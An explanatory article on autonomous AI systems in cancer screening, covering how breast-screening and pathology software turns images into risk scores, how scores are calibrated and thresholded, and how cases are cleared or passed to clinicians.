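# Autonomous cancer-screening systems: how they decide who is referred, and how to analyse the safety of those decisions

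## Cancer screening, referral and the meaning of autonomy

An autonomous cancer-screening system is software that decides from a scan or photograph whether a person needs further tests, with no clinician reviewing the case. In Europe, the Berlin company Vara already holds a certificate for software that reports some mammograms (breast X-rays) as normal without anyone reading them, and the British product DERM discharges some patients whose doctors suspected skin cancer. Each takes over one step in a pathway that clinicians used to run entirely themselves. How much harm an error does depends largely on whether the rest of the pathway can still catch it.

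### People without symptoms and people with them

Screening means testing people who feel well. In England the National Health Service (NHS) invites women for a first mammogram between 50 and 53 and then every three years until they turn 71 (NHS, *Your guide to NHS breast screening*, 2025). Very few of them have cancer. In 2024/25 the programme screened 2.15 million women and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 for every 1,000 women (NHS England, *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high*, 2026).

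Someone with a symptom such as a lump or a changing mole instead sees a general practitioner (GP), who refers them urgently if cancer is likely enough. NICE, the body that writes England's clinical guidelines, based its advice on a 3% chance of cancer. In practice, a higher proportion of those referred have cancer. NHS England's *FDS Activity and Performance by End Reason and Suspected Tumour, November 2025* (2026) records that 47,687 people in England learned the outcome of an urgent referral for suspected breast cancer that month, and 3,581 of them (7.5%) had cancer. For suspected skin cancer, it was 3,469 out of 61,539 (5.6%). The breast figure may include some women referred from screening. Cancer is still several times as common in these groups as among women who attend a routine mammogram, so a test that is safe enough for ruling out cancer in one setting may not be safe enough in the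 other.

At a screening appointment a mammographer takes two X-rays of each breast, and the woman goes home. Specialists read the images later, and she should have a result within two weeks. About 96 women in 100 learn that they need no further tests for now. The other four are referred to an assessment clinic, which is known in breast screening as "recall". A specialist there may examine the breasts, take more mammograms, scan with ultrasound or remove a small piece of tissue for testing (a biopsy). These tests find cancer in one of the four.

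The wait for that appointment is usually short. The Northern Ireland Breast Screening Programme offered an appointment within three weeks of the mammogram to 98.7% of the women who needed one in 2023/24, according to its *BSP Annual Report 2023 24* (2026). Reaching a diagnosis can take longer. NHS England wants 75% of people with an urgent referral, whether from a GP or from screening, to have a diagnosis or an all-clear within 28 days. Only about half of those who had cancer got their diagnosis in that time, according to Cancer Research UK's *Just half of urgently referred cancer patients are diagnosed on time* (2025).

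A referral therefore sends a person for better tests rather than giving a diagnosis. Those tests identify most needless referrals within weeks, though the person has been worried and has sometimes had a needle biopsy. A woman who is cleared has no further tests to catch a mistake. She is next screened in three years, and if she already had cancer, the most likely way to find it sooner is that she notices a change herself and sees her GP.

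### Two readers or one

The NHS programme's *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024) requires two people to read every mammogram (double reading) and each reader to report at least 5,000 cases a year. Readers can be radiologists, the doctors who specialise in medical images, or radiographers, who normally take the X-rays but can train to read them. Each service can choose whether to hide the first reader's opinion from the second, though the guidance notes that paper forms can reveal it anyway.

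When the two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* reports that of 46 English centres in the CO-OPS trial, 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group. To lower a high recall rate, some centres also send cases to arbitration when both readers want a referral.

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) measured the effect of double reading with arbitration, using a year of records on 805,206 women from 33 English centres. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of the women. At least one of the two readers would have recalled 6.19%, and arbitration cut that to 4.08%, lower than the first reader's rate. The second reader caught 627 cancers that the first reader missed, nearly 9% of the total of 7,055. These extra cancers tended to be smaller and lower-grade, and a larger share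 of them had not spread beyond the milk ducts, so the 9% figure probably overstates the second reader's benefit to women's health.

The drop in needless referrals came from the arbitrators. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a Dutch comparison of 99,013 screens, found that adding the second reader's referrals to the first's raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screens, but also raised needless referrals from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000. Arbitrators can only remove referrals, though. They never see a cancer that both readers missed, or one that software cleared without a human reading the screen.

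In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, examined 458,175 screens done by tomosynthesis, an X-ray technique that produces a layered image of the breast. Radiologists recalled 8.3% of the women and found 5.8 cancers per 1,000 screens. That is twice the English recall rate, with fewer cancers found per screen. The comparison favours England because most of the American women had had a mammogram one to three years earlier, which leaves fewer new cancers to find, and nearly a quarter were under 50.

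Single reading exposes each patient to the habits of one reader. In the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures*, updated in 2026, only 71.5% of American radiologists using tomosynthesis kept their recall rate within the range experts recommend.

### Counting right and wrong answers

The English figures are enough to fill a two-by-two table. The NHS leaflet gives 40 referrals for every 1,000 women screened. For the same number of women, the NHS guidance *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024) gives about 9 cancers found at screening and about 3 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next screen is due.

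| Per 1,000 women screened | Cancer found at screening or before the next screen | No cancer found in that time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 9 | 31 | 40 |
| Cleared | 3 | 957 | 960 |
| Total | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come out of these cells:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with cancer whom the programme refers: 9 of 12, or 75%.
- Specificity is the share of people without cancer whom it clears: 957 of 988, or 96.9%.
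- Positive predictive value is the share of referred people who have cancer: 9 of 40, or 22.5%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who are free of cancer: 957 of 960, or 99.7%.
- The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 people screened, here 9.
- The recall rate is the share of everyone screened who gets a referral, here 4%.

A sensitivity of 75% needs careful interpretation because an interval cancer is not always a missed cancer. Some tumours grow from invisible to palpable in under three years. When reviewers re-examine the earlier mammograms, they find no visible cancer in about 80% of cases. In another 13%, the signs were so faint that most readers would have missed them, and in the remaining 7%, most readers would have caught the cancer. If only that last group is counted as errors, sensitivity rises to about 98%.

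The length of follow-up also affects measured sensitivity. Onega and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 87.4% for American radiologists, but they counted only cancers diagnosed within 12 months of the screen. The English count covers 36 months, so the two percentages cannot sensibly be compared. Neither method counts a cancer as missed if it was present at one screen, caused no symptoms and was found at the next.

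Negative predictive value can easily mislead, although it seems the natural measure for software that clears cases. A programme that cleared all 1,000 women without looking at any images would score 98.8%, because only 12 of them have cancer. The measure also depends on how common cancer is in the group being tested. If the test had the same sensitivity and specificity as in the table but was used on people of whom 7.5% have cancer, as in the urgent breast referrals, its positive predictive value would rise to about 66%, but the share of cleared people who have cancer would rise more than sixfold, from about 1 in 320 to about 1 in 49.

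A low recall rate can also be a sign of a problem. The image-reading guidance warns that services recalling fewer than 2% of women may be finding fewer cancers, and suggests that they check their interval cancers.

### Four jobs for software

People in the field use "autonomous" loosely, as Vara complains in its account of the history. AI can do four different jobs in reading a scan, and only one is autonomous in the sense that matters here.

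The oldest tools mark parts of a mammogram for the radiologist to inspect, without judging how suspicious those parts are. Companies have sold this software since the early 2000s, but it marked too many harmless spots. About a decade ago, developers began using deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many example images, to build software that also scores how suspicious each finding or the whole case is. The radiologist still reads every mammogram and may ignore the score.

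Software can go further by replacing one of the two readers. Its opinion then counts as a reading, and any disagreement with the human reader goes to arbitration. In *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) cite the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. They think AI could at least partly replace one reader. This arrangement is not autonomous, because one clinician still looks at each woman's images.

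A screening system is autonomous when it closes a case alone. The software reports the scan as normal, and the person gets that result without a clinician having looked at the scan. In August 2025, Schiaffino and colleagues advised that all commercial AI for breast imaging was still, at best, an aid that radiologists may always overrule.

The precedent comes from eye care. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration permitted the sale of IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and needs no specialist to review its result (law firm Jones Day, *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device*, 2018). It gives one of two answers: refer the patient to an eye care professional, or screen again in 12 months (quoted in American College of Physicians, *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems*,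 2018).

Most autonomous systems in cancer screening act alone only when they clear a case, and they pass every other case to people. Under Vara's certificate, at least one radiologist reads every mammogram the software does not clear, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. A person therefore reviews each case before the software can cause a needless referral. The errors the software makes entirely on its own are cancers it wrongly clears, with no follow-up test to correct the mistake.

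### Why health services want it

Most of the work in breast screening is clearing normal mammograms. Vara, which has a product to sell, puts the share of normal mammograms at around 97%, close to the NHS leaflet's figure of 96 women in 100 who need no further tests. Two trained people look at nearly all of these normal mammograms while searching for the few abnormal ones.

Qualified readers are scarce. The NHS began using radiographers as readers because workloads were rising and there were too few radiologists, according to a Radiological Society of North America release carried by DOTmed. England screens 2.15 million women a year, and reading each woman's images twice takes 4.3 million readings before any arbitration. That is enough for 860 readers to each meet the annual minimum of 5,000. The number of women screened also rose by 10.3% in one year.

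The shortage alone does not justify autonomy, at least where two people read each scan. If software replaced one reader on every case, England would save 2.15 million readings a year and a clinician would still see every woman's images. Software could save as many readings by clearing half of the cases unread and leaving the rest to two readers, but then no clinician would see the scans of more than a million women. Autonomy is worthwhile only for a service that wants to save more than half of its readings, or has good evidence that clearing cases unread is at least as safe as replacing one reader.

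American clinics face a starker choice because only one radiologist reads each scan, so AI has no second reader to replace. Schiaffino and colleagues cite studies showing that AI can help a radiologist read tomosynthesis images 23% to 29% faster. Reducing radiologists' workload further would mean that no person reads some of the scans.

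## How a scan and a patient's data become a risk score

Software that clears mammograms gives each case a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning that cancer is more likely. Women who score below a threshold get a normal result. The score concerns cancer that may be present now. Other software forecasts future cancer, such as DeepHealth's Mammo Risk, which estimates a woman's risk over the next three to five years even when her mammogram shows no sign of cancer, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026).

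A system from the American company Whiterabbit.ai is a good worked example because its developers have published most of the steps. Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues describe it in *A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography* (2024). They developed it on 123,248 mammograms, 6,161 of them with cancer, then simulated its use on past cases from two American institutions and one British one. It would have cleared between 19.5% and 41.6% of the mammograms, depending on the institution, and missed 2 of the 969 cancers that radiologists had found. Whiterabbit.ai paid for the work and employs most of the researchers.

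### From the images to one score

The software first checks whether it can use the images. A standard mammogram has four, one from above and one at an angle for each breast. Google's screening software accepts only cases with exactly four images, and it excludes women with implants and women whose images are too poor to read. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) applied these rules to 50,000 women from two London centres and excluded 4,354 (8.7%). Two people would still have to read those cases.

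Pathology software needs similar checks. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes COBIx, a British tool that examines bowel biopsies. COBIx rejects slides that are out of focus or folded, or that contain the wrong kind of tissue. Rejected slides go to a pathologist.

The next step is to standardise the images. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) built an experimental system for clearing mammograms. They cropped each image to the breast, flipped images of the right breast so that all images faced the same way, and resized them to 1520 by 912 pixels.

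The Whiterabbit.ai system then uses deep learning models to analyse each image separately. In a second stage, another model combines the results into one probability for the whole case. The system's model card, *Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography* by Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues (2025), lists earlier BI-RADS grades among the information that the second stage adds. BI-RADS is the American scale for reporting mammograms, on which 1 means normal, 2 means a harmless finding and 0 means that the woman needs more imaging.

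| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| First | Each image by itself | An analysis of that image |
| Second | The analyses of both views of both breasts, the earlier mammogram, earlier BI-RADS grades and the woman's age | One probability of cancer for the case |

Radiologists combine images for much the same reasons. A shadow in one view may be overlapping normal tissue, and the other view can show whether it is. Dense tissue in one breast is less worrying if the other looks the same, and a lump that has not changed in six years is less worrying than a new one.

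Often there is no earlier scan to compare. *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography* (Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports that earlier images and results were available for 71.2% of cases from the main American institution, 35.8% of the British cases and 4.1% of cases from the other American institution. The system cleared 41.6%, 36.8% and 19.5% of cases respectively. It cleared a larger share of cases where earlier scans were more common, which suggests that they help. The evidence is weak, though, because the institution with the fewest earlier scans was also the only one that supplied no training data.

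### Systems that use the image alone

Other products don't use the patient's history. *Triaging mammography with Artificial Intelligence*, by Friedewald, Sieniek and colleagues, used a version of Google's software that takes only the four standard views. The Danish study *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* used Lunit's software, which scores suspicious regions in each view. Each breast gets the highest score from its views, and the woman gets the higher of her two breast scores.

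Shafie and colleagues also use the highest image score, because one suspicious image should be enough to keep a case with the radiologists. This is cautious, but it gives a faint mark that appears in both views of a breast no more weight than one that appears in a single view, although a mark in both views is more likely to be real. A network can learn relationships between views if it processes them together. *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2019) describes such a network, with a separate branch for each of the four views.

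It is unclear how much software gains from a patient's history. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* reports that entries in an international contest with more than 1,100 participants did no better when they had clinical data and earlier scans. The organisers suspected that participants had not made full use of the earlier scans.

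Human readers use earlier images. In the study by Warren and colleagues, pairs of readers arbitrated cases in which the software had replaced the second reader, and they said that earlier images had changed their decision in 60% of the cases that had any. They overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer, though most of those cancers were found only later. Three-quarters of these women had earlier images, compared with half of all the arbitrated cases, so reassuring comparisons with earlier images may have led readers to dismiss some real cancers.

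### Where the training labels come from

Developers train a network by adjusting it until its scores match their labels on the training cases, so those labels determine what counts as "cancer".

The easiest label to get is a radiologist's opinion, which every mammogram already has. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* points out that a network trained on these opinions may also learn to flag the harmless things that worry radiologists. Biopsy results avoid this problem, but few women have a biopsy. For everyone else, developers have to wait and see whether cancer appears.

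Pedemonte and colleagues used both kinds of evidence. They counted a breast as having cancer if a biopsy after the screen found cancer or if an interval cancer appeared later. A breast with a benign biopsy result counted as negative. A breast without a biopsy counted as negative only if the woman had another examination at least two years later and no biopsy anywhere in her records. They left out cases that met none of these rules. They gave each remaining case the more serious of its two breasts' labels.

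These rules give clean labels, but they exclude women who stopped attending and many whose records are ambiguous. A system may therefore do somewhat better on the remaining cases than it would on everyone who attends screening.

The length of follow-up also changes the label. Friedewald and colleagues counted a case as positive if cancer was diagnosed within 15 months of the screen, and as negative only if another screen at least 21 months later was clear. They wanted the software to learn from cancers that radiologists had missed, but still flag findings that a doctor could act on. With a longer window, the network would have to learn from more "cancer" images in which the tumour was not yet visible.

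How much this matters is clearest in testing. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's software on the mammograms of 115,973 British women and followed them for 39 months. Counting only cancers found at the screen itself, its sensitivity was 91.3%. Counting every cancer found in the 39 months, it was 54.1%:

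| When the cancer was found | Cancers | Share the software flagged | Cancers flagged (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the screen | 876 | 91.3% | 800 |
| Between screens | 336 | 25.0% | 84 |
| At the next screen | 789 | 25.1% | 198 |
| All | 2,001 | 54.1% | 1,082 |

The first human reader managed 43.7% on the longer count.

### Learning from one label per case

Labels usually apply to a whole case, while the cancer occupies a small part of it. Copying the label to every image would train the network on many wrong labels. One of the datasets Shafie and colleagues used has 652 images from 149 women with cancer, but only 337 show a breast with cancer, so the other 315 would be mislabelled.

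The problem is more extreme in pathology. A scan of a whole microscope slide is far too large for a network to process at once, so developers cut it into thousands of small tiles. The pathologist may report that the slide contains cancer without saying where, and outlining every tumour by hand would take too long.

The usual solution is multiple-instance learning, which assumes that a slide has cancer if and only if at least one of its tiles does. In the basic version, the network scores every tile and the highest score becomes the slide's score. Training raises that score if the slide has cancer and lowers it if it doesn't. Over many slides, the network learns to give high scores to patterns that occur only in cancer, though nobody has labelled the tiles. Many newer versions instead use a weighted average of the tiles, and the network learns the weights too.

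Developers can mix the two approaches. In *Deep Learning to Improve Breast Cancer Early Detection on Screening Mammography* (2017), Shen, Margolies and Rothstein used outlined tumours only at the start of training, and labels for whole images after that. COBIx relies more on human annotation. It learned from annotated slides to find glands and cell nuclei, and it uses their features to classify each slide.

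A network trained on broad labels can give a high score to anything that tends to accompany the disease. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays labelled only for the presence of each condition. In 15 of the 18 cases where one of the networks correctly and confidently reported a collapsed lung, the upper right lung influenced it most, as it did in all eight of its confident false alarms. The network seems to have learned where collapsed lungs usually were in its training data, though the heatmaps behind this finding are only suggestive and the number of cases is small.

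### Why 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance

A score is calibrated if it matches how often cancer occurs, so that 90% of the cases that score 0.9 have cancer. Many scores are not calibrated. Friedewald and colleagues, for example, call the output of Google's software an "uncalibrated score".

A risk score may not be a probability, partly because developers often change the mix of cases used in training. Cancer is so rare in screening that a network could do well in training by labelling every case normal, so developers may train it on a much higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see. Shafie and colleagues did this, and therefore do not treat their scores as probabilities.

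Suppose that half of the training cases had cancer and that the scores were perfectly calibrated for that mix. To find what a score means in a screening clinic, we convert it to odds and adjust for how common cancer is there:

odds in the clinic = odds from the score × (odds of cancer among clinic patients ÷ odds of cancer among training cases)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the training data, where half the cases had cancer. English screening finds about 9 cancers per 1,000 women, which is odds of 9 to 991. Multiplying the two gives corrected odds of 9 × 9/991, or about 0.08, so a woman with a score of 0.9 has a 7.6% chance of cancer, or about 1 in 13.

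This adjustment leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so software with badly calibrated scores can still separate suspicious cases from normal ones if someone has chosen the threshold using real outcomes. *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (Ghawami, 2026) reports that models predicting cancer survival from slides and genetic data can rank patients well and still give inaccurate probabilities. One model put patients in the right order about 82% of the time but failed the calibration test on all five splits of the data. Of 290 such tests across all the models, 166 showed significant miscalibration, although some of the failures may come from the way Ghawami reconstructed survival curves from the models' scores.

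Developers can correct scores after training, often by temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw output by a constant before converting it to a probability. A constant above 1 pulls scores towards the middle, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. Developers fit the constant on cases with known outcomes, and it may not suit another hospital. Zhang and colleagues fitted it on X-rays from the dataset they had trained on, then tested the networks on X-rays from a different hospital system. Overall calibration hardly changed, but average confidence in wrong answers rose in all four tests, in one case from 72% to 76%. They had fitted the constant on only 202 images, so a larger set might have done better.

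Networks can also give confident scores to images unlike any they were trained on. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a mathematical reason for this in ReLU networks, a very common type. A ReLU network divides all possible inputs into regions and applies a simple linear formula within each. The outermost regions go on forever, so as an input moves further out, the raw output usually keeps growing in magnitude and the score gets closer to 0 or 1. The result does not carry over directly to images, because pixel values have upper and lower limits. It does explain why developers cannot count on a strange image to get a score near the middle, since nothing in the formula moves the score there when an input is unfamiliar.

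### Estimating how uncertain a score is

A system that could identify its own unreliable scores could leave those cases to people. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), several of whom work at Vara, proposed such a system in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. It decides alone only when its estimated certainty is high. However, according to Jia and colleagues, researchers have not agreed on the best way to calculate that certainty.

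One approach is to train several networks and compare or average their scores (an ensemble). Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, tried this with two networks on 917 images of cervical cells. Averaging was much better at placing the mistakes among the least confident answers. Going from the most confident answer to the least, the ensemble could classify 72.8% of the cells before making an error, compared with 18.3% for the better single network. But its calibration was worse, and when it had to classify every cell, it missed 14 abnormal ones instead of 10. That difference could be chance, but an ensemble can still be better at giving its errors low confidence without missing fewer cancers. Networks trained on the same cases may also make the same mistakes, and so agree on a wrong answer.

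The other approach is to run the same software repeatedly on slightly altered copies of an image. If small changes move the score a lot, the score is probably unreliable. Friedewald and colleagues ran their networks on 20 randomly altered copies, instead of the 500 used in the original research, to save time and computing power. They used only the average, though the spread of the 20 scores could have measured uncertainty. This method tests only the kinds of change that the developers thought to make. If a network gives no weight to a certain type of tumour, it will probably miss such tumours in all 20 runs and produce similar scores, which would look reliable.

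A Dutch study of 41,469 mammograms, reported in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), shows both the promise and the limits of such measures. The researchers used half of the mammograms to set the thresholds and half for testing. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the average score for the most suspicious region. Entropy is highest when that average is near the middle of the scale. The software's results were classed as certain for 38% of the mammograms, and on those it separated cancers from normal cases much better than on the rest. Results were more often uncertain for younger women with dense breasts, who would therefore benefit least from faster reading. One woman whose cancer the software would have missed also had a result classed as certain. Entropy cannot detect that kind of error, because it can be just as low when the score is wrong as when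 it is right.

### What a clinician may know

Even a perfectly calibrated score reflects only the information that went into it. The Whiterabbit.ai system uses more information than most, but not symptoms, past operations or the results of other tests. It therefore cannot take account of a lump that a woman reports to the mammographer but that the X-ray does not show. A scar from an old operation can look like a tumour, and a reader who knows about the operation will worry less about the scar.

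Jia and colleagues give two examples from bowel biopsies. Graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted immune cells attack the patient's body, is so rare that COBIx has not learned to detect it, but a pathologist who knows the patient has had a transplant will look for it. In the second example, the doctor who took the biopsy has also seen the inside of the bowel through a camera. If that doctor saw something abnormal but COBIx classifies the biopsy as normal with high confidence, one of them may be wrong.

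They propose building this knowledge into the rules for using the software. A transplant patient's biopsy would go straight to a pathologist. COBIx could report a biopsy as normal on its own only if the camera examination was also normal. In breast screening, a similar rule would send every woman who reports a lump to a clinician, however low her score.

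## How a risk score becomes a referral decision

To turn a risk score into a referral decision, someone must choose an operating point and decide what happens to the cases on either side of it. The simplest rule is to refer everyone who scores above that point and clear everyone below it. The best operating point depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to refer someone needlessly.

### Deriving the threshold

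Suppose that a person has a probability p of having cancer, and that the only choices are to refer them or to clear them. Let H_miss be the harm of a missed cancer and H_false the harm of a needless referral. Clearing does harm only if the person has cancer, so its expected harm is p × H_miss. Referring does harm only if they don't, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × H_false. Referral is the better choice when

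p × H_miss > (1 − p) × H_false

Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

p > H_false ÷ (H_false + H_miss)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 100), or about 1%. If 100 women each have a 2% chance of cancer, clearing them all would miss two cancers, which is as bad as 200 needless referrals. Referring them all would cause only 98 needless referrals, so they should be referred.

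The threshold is the lowest risk that leads to a referral, and most people who are referred have a higher risk. That is why 22.5% of the women referred in English breast screening can have cancer even if the programme's threshold is near 1%.

The formula comes from Pauker and Kassirer's model for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines the benefit of treatment as the difference between how a sick patient fares with it and without it. Similarly, H_miss is how much worse off a person with cancer is after being cleared than after being referred, which is less than the whole harm of having cancer. A tumour that would have been just as treatable a year later adds little to H_miss.

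### Where the ratio of harms comes from

One way to estimate the ratio is to work backwards from what radiologists do. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), most of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, take this approach in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*. Radiologists who refer more women find more cancers, but each extra referral is less likely to find one. If they stop at the point where 112 more referrals would find one more cancer, they are treating that cancer as worth 111 needless referrals.

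Fan and colleagues estimated this ratio for European double reading, at a referral rate of 3.2%. For American radiologists, they took a ratio of 162 from earlier research. The corresponding thresholds are about 0.9% and 0.6%, so a ratio of 100 is close to current practice. But the method assumes that radiologists already use the best threshold, so it cannot be used to judge whether they should refer more women or fewer. The estimates also vary with the statistical model.

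Another way is to ask patients. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. They suggest that most men's thresholds might lie between 10% and 40%, which means ratios between 9 and 1.5. These are far below the ratios for mammography, partly because a biopsy is a greater burden than an appointment for more images.

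Patients therefore differ in the threshold they would choose, and Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for this to the formula. Someone who minds the harms of the intervention twice as much as the average patient has a threshold twice as high. Screening software normally applies one operating point to everybody.

### From a probability to an operating point

If a service wants to refer women whose risk of cancer is at least 1%, it would be a mistake to set the operating point at 0.01 unless the software's scores are calibrated. The network in the earlier example learned from cases of which half had cancer, so its score of 0.01 means a risk of about 1 in 11,000 in English screening. An operating point of 0.01 would therefore refer women with about a hundredth of the intended risk. To refer at a risk of 1%, the service would have to set it at about 0.52.

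Vickers and colleagues require a probability before they apply a threshold. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* argues that any difference between the predicted and true probability lowers the net benefit, which is the value of the cancers found minus the weighted harm of the false alarms.

Developers often set the referral threshold without using probabilities. They run the software on past cases with known outcomes and pick the score that gives an acceptable sensitivity or referral rate. This works with uncalibrated scores, at least until the scanners or patients change, but it doesn't state how much worse a miss is than a needless referral. A service can work out that ratio from the proportion of cases scoring close to the threshold that have cancer. If 1 in 101 of them does, the service is treating a miss as 100 times as bad as a needless referral.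 This estimate needs a lot of data, because even 1,000 such cases would contain only about 10 cancers.

### A much lower threshold for clearing a case unread

The 1% threshold applies when the only choices are to refer or to clear. Software that clears mammograms can also pass a case to a radiologist. The radiologist's reading corresponds to the test in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which sets one threshold between doing nothing and testing, and a higher one between testing and treating straight away.

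A human reading is worthwhile if the harm it prevents, by finding cancers, is greater than the harm it causes through needless referrals. If we ignore the cost of the reader's time, the condition is

p × (reader's sensitivity) × H_miss > (1 − p) × (reader's rate of needless referral) × H_false

In the English figures from earlier, human reading has a sensitivity of 75% and leads to needless referral for 31 of every 988 women without cancer. If a miss is again counted as 100 times as bad as a needless referral, a human reading is worthwhile above a risk of about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,400. A woman with a risk of 0.5% would be below the threshold for referral but at about 12 times the threshold for a human reading.

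The figure is approximate. Cancers with low scores are probably harder for readers to see too, and readers' time is scarce. Both factors would raise the threshold. Readers probably make fewer needless referrals among low-scoring cases, which would lower it. But a service that used the 1% threshold to decide which cases nobody reads would be accepting far too much risk.

### Decision referral

Leibig and colleagues proposed a rule they call decision referral, which uses two score thresholds. The software labels a case normal if it scores below the lower threshold. All other cases go to a radiologist, who does not see the software's assessment at first. If the radiologist judges a case normal but it scored above the upper threshold, a warning called the "safety net" appears. According to Vara's *Decision Referral*, the warning shows the suspicious part of the image, and the radiologist can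 reconsider.

Clearing normal cases prevents some needless referrals, but it can only lower the radiologist's sensitivity, because some of those cases will have cancer. The safety net catches cancers that the radiologist missed, but it also gives some false warnings. Leibig and colleagues looked for settings at which the combination found more cancers and led to fewer needless referrals than the radiologist alone.

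They chose the operating points on one set of German mammograms and tested them on others. Their main setting put the lower point where the software had a sensitivity of 97%, and the upper point where it had a specificity of 98%. These were the results on 82,851 mammograms from two screening sites that had supplied no training data:

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Mammograms correctly cleared by the software |
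|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| Software on every case | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, clearing more and warning less | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, clearing less and warning more | 91.8% | 92.6% | 44.5% |

The software performed worse than the average radiologist when it decided every case, but it improved the radiologist's results when it decided only the cases with the lowest and highest risk scores.

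These figures come from a 2022 simulation that Vara paid for, and they are weaker evidence about unread clearing than they may seem. The German programme had found every cancer in the test at screening, usually with two radiologists reading each case. Two readers therefore found 100% of the cancers by definition, and the safety net could only catch cancers that the other reader had already found. The test also left out interval cancers, so it could not show whether the software would find cancers that both readers had missed.

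The overall improvement hides a drawback of the lower operating point. At a sensitivity of 97%, about 3% of cancers score low enough for the software to label them normal, or roughly 84 of the 2,793 in this test. In a programme with two readers, the second might still find them. Leibig and colleagues suggest that both readers could use decision referral to save more work, but then neither would examine those 84 cases. They say this approach needs more research, including on interval cancers.

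The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every normal label and every warning. Leibig and colleagues intended the software to fill in a normal report for a radiologist to approve, so their proposal kept a person in charge of each case. Clearing cases without a radiologist reading them removes that approval step. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* has since extended the research from simulations to routine screening in Germany.

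The Dutch researchers who measured uncertainty by entropy tested a similar rule. Whenever the software's result was certain, it alone decided whether to refer the woman. Two radiologists read all the other mammograms. The rule cut radiologists' workload by 38%, with referral and detection rates close to those of ordinary double reading, as Applied Radiology reported in *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025). In their conclusion, quoted by AJMC, the researchers suggest a more cautious version in which software alone reads only the cases with low scores and high certainty. One of them told RSNA that radiology was "not there yet" on sending women home without a radiologist seeing their mammograms.

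### Learning when to defer to a clinician

A radiologist may do worse than the software on some cases it scores with low confidence, so low confidence alone is a weak reason to pass a case to one. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) address this in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* with CoDoC, a system developed mainly at Google and DeepMind. It is added to existing diagnostic software and, for each past case, needs only the software's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease.

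CoDoC estimates how often the software and the clinician are right at each score. It uses the software's answer at scores where the software does better and passes the case to the clinician at scores where the clinician does better. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes the usual pattern, in which CoDoC accepts the software's answer at very low and very high scores and defers to the clinician at scores in the middle.

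Someone still has to choose how to trade sensitivity against specificity, and this choice again implies a ratio of harms. In a group where 1% have cancer, one percentage point of sensitivity changes the result for 1 person in 10,000, and one point of specificity changes it for 99. Weighting the two points equally therefore treats a missed cancer as 99 times as bad as a needless referral.

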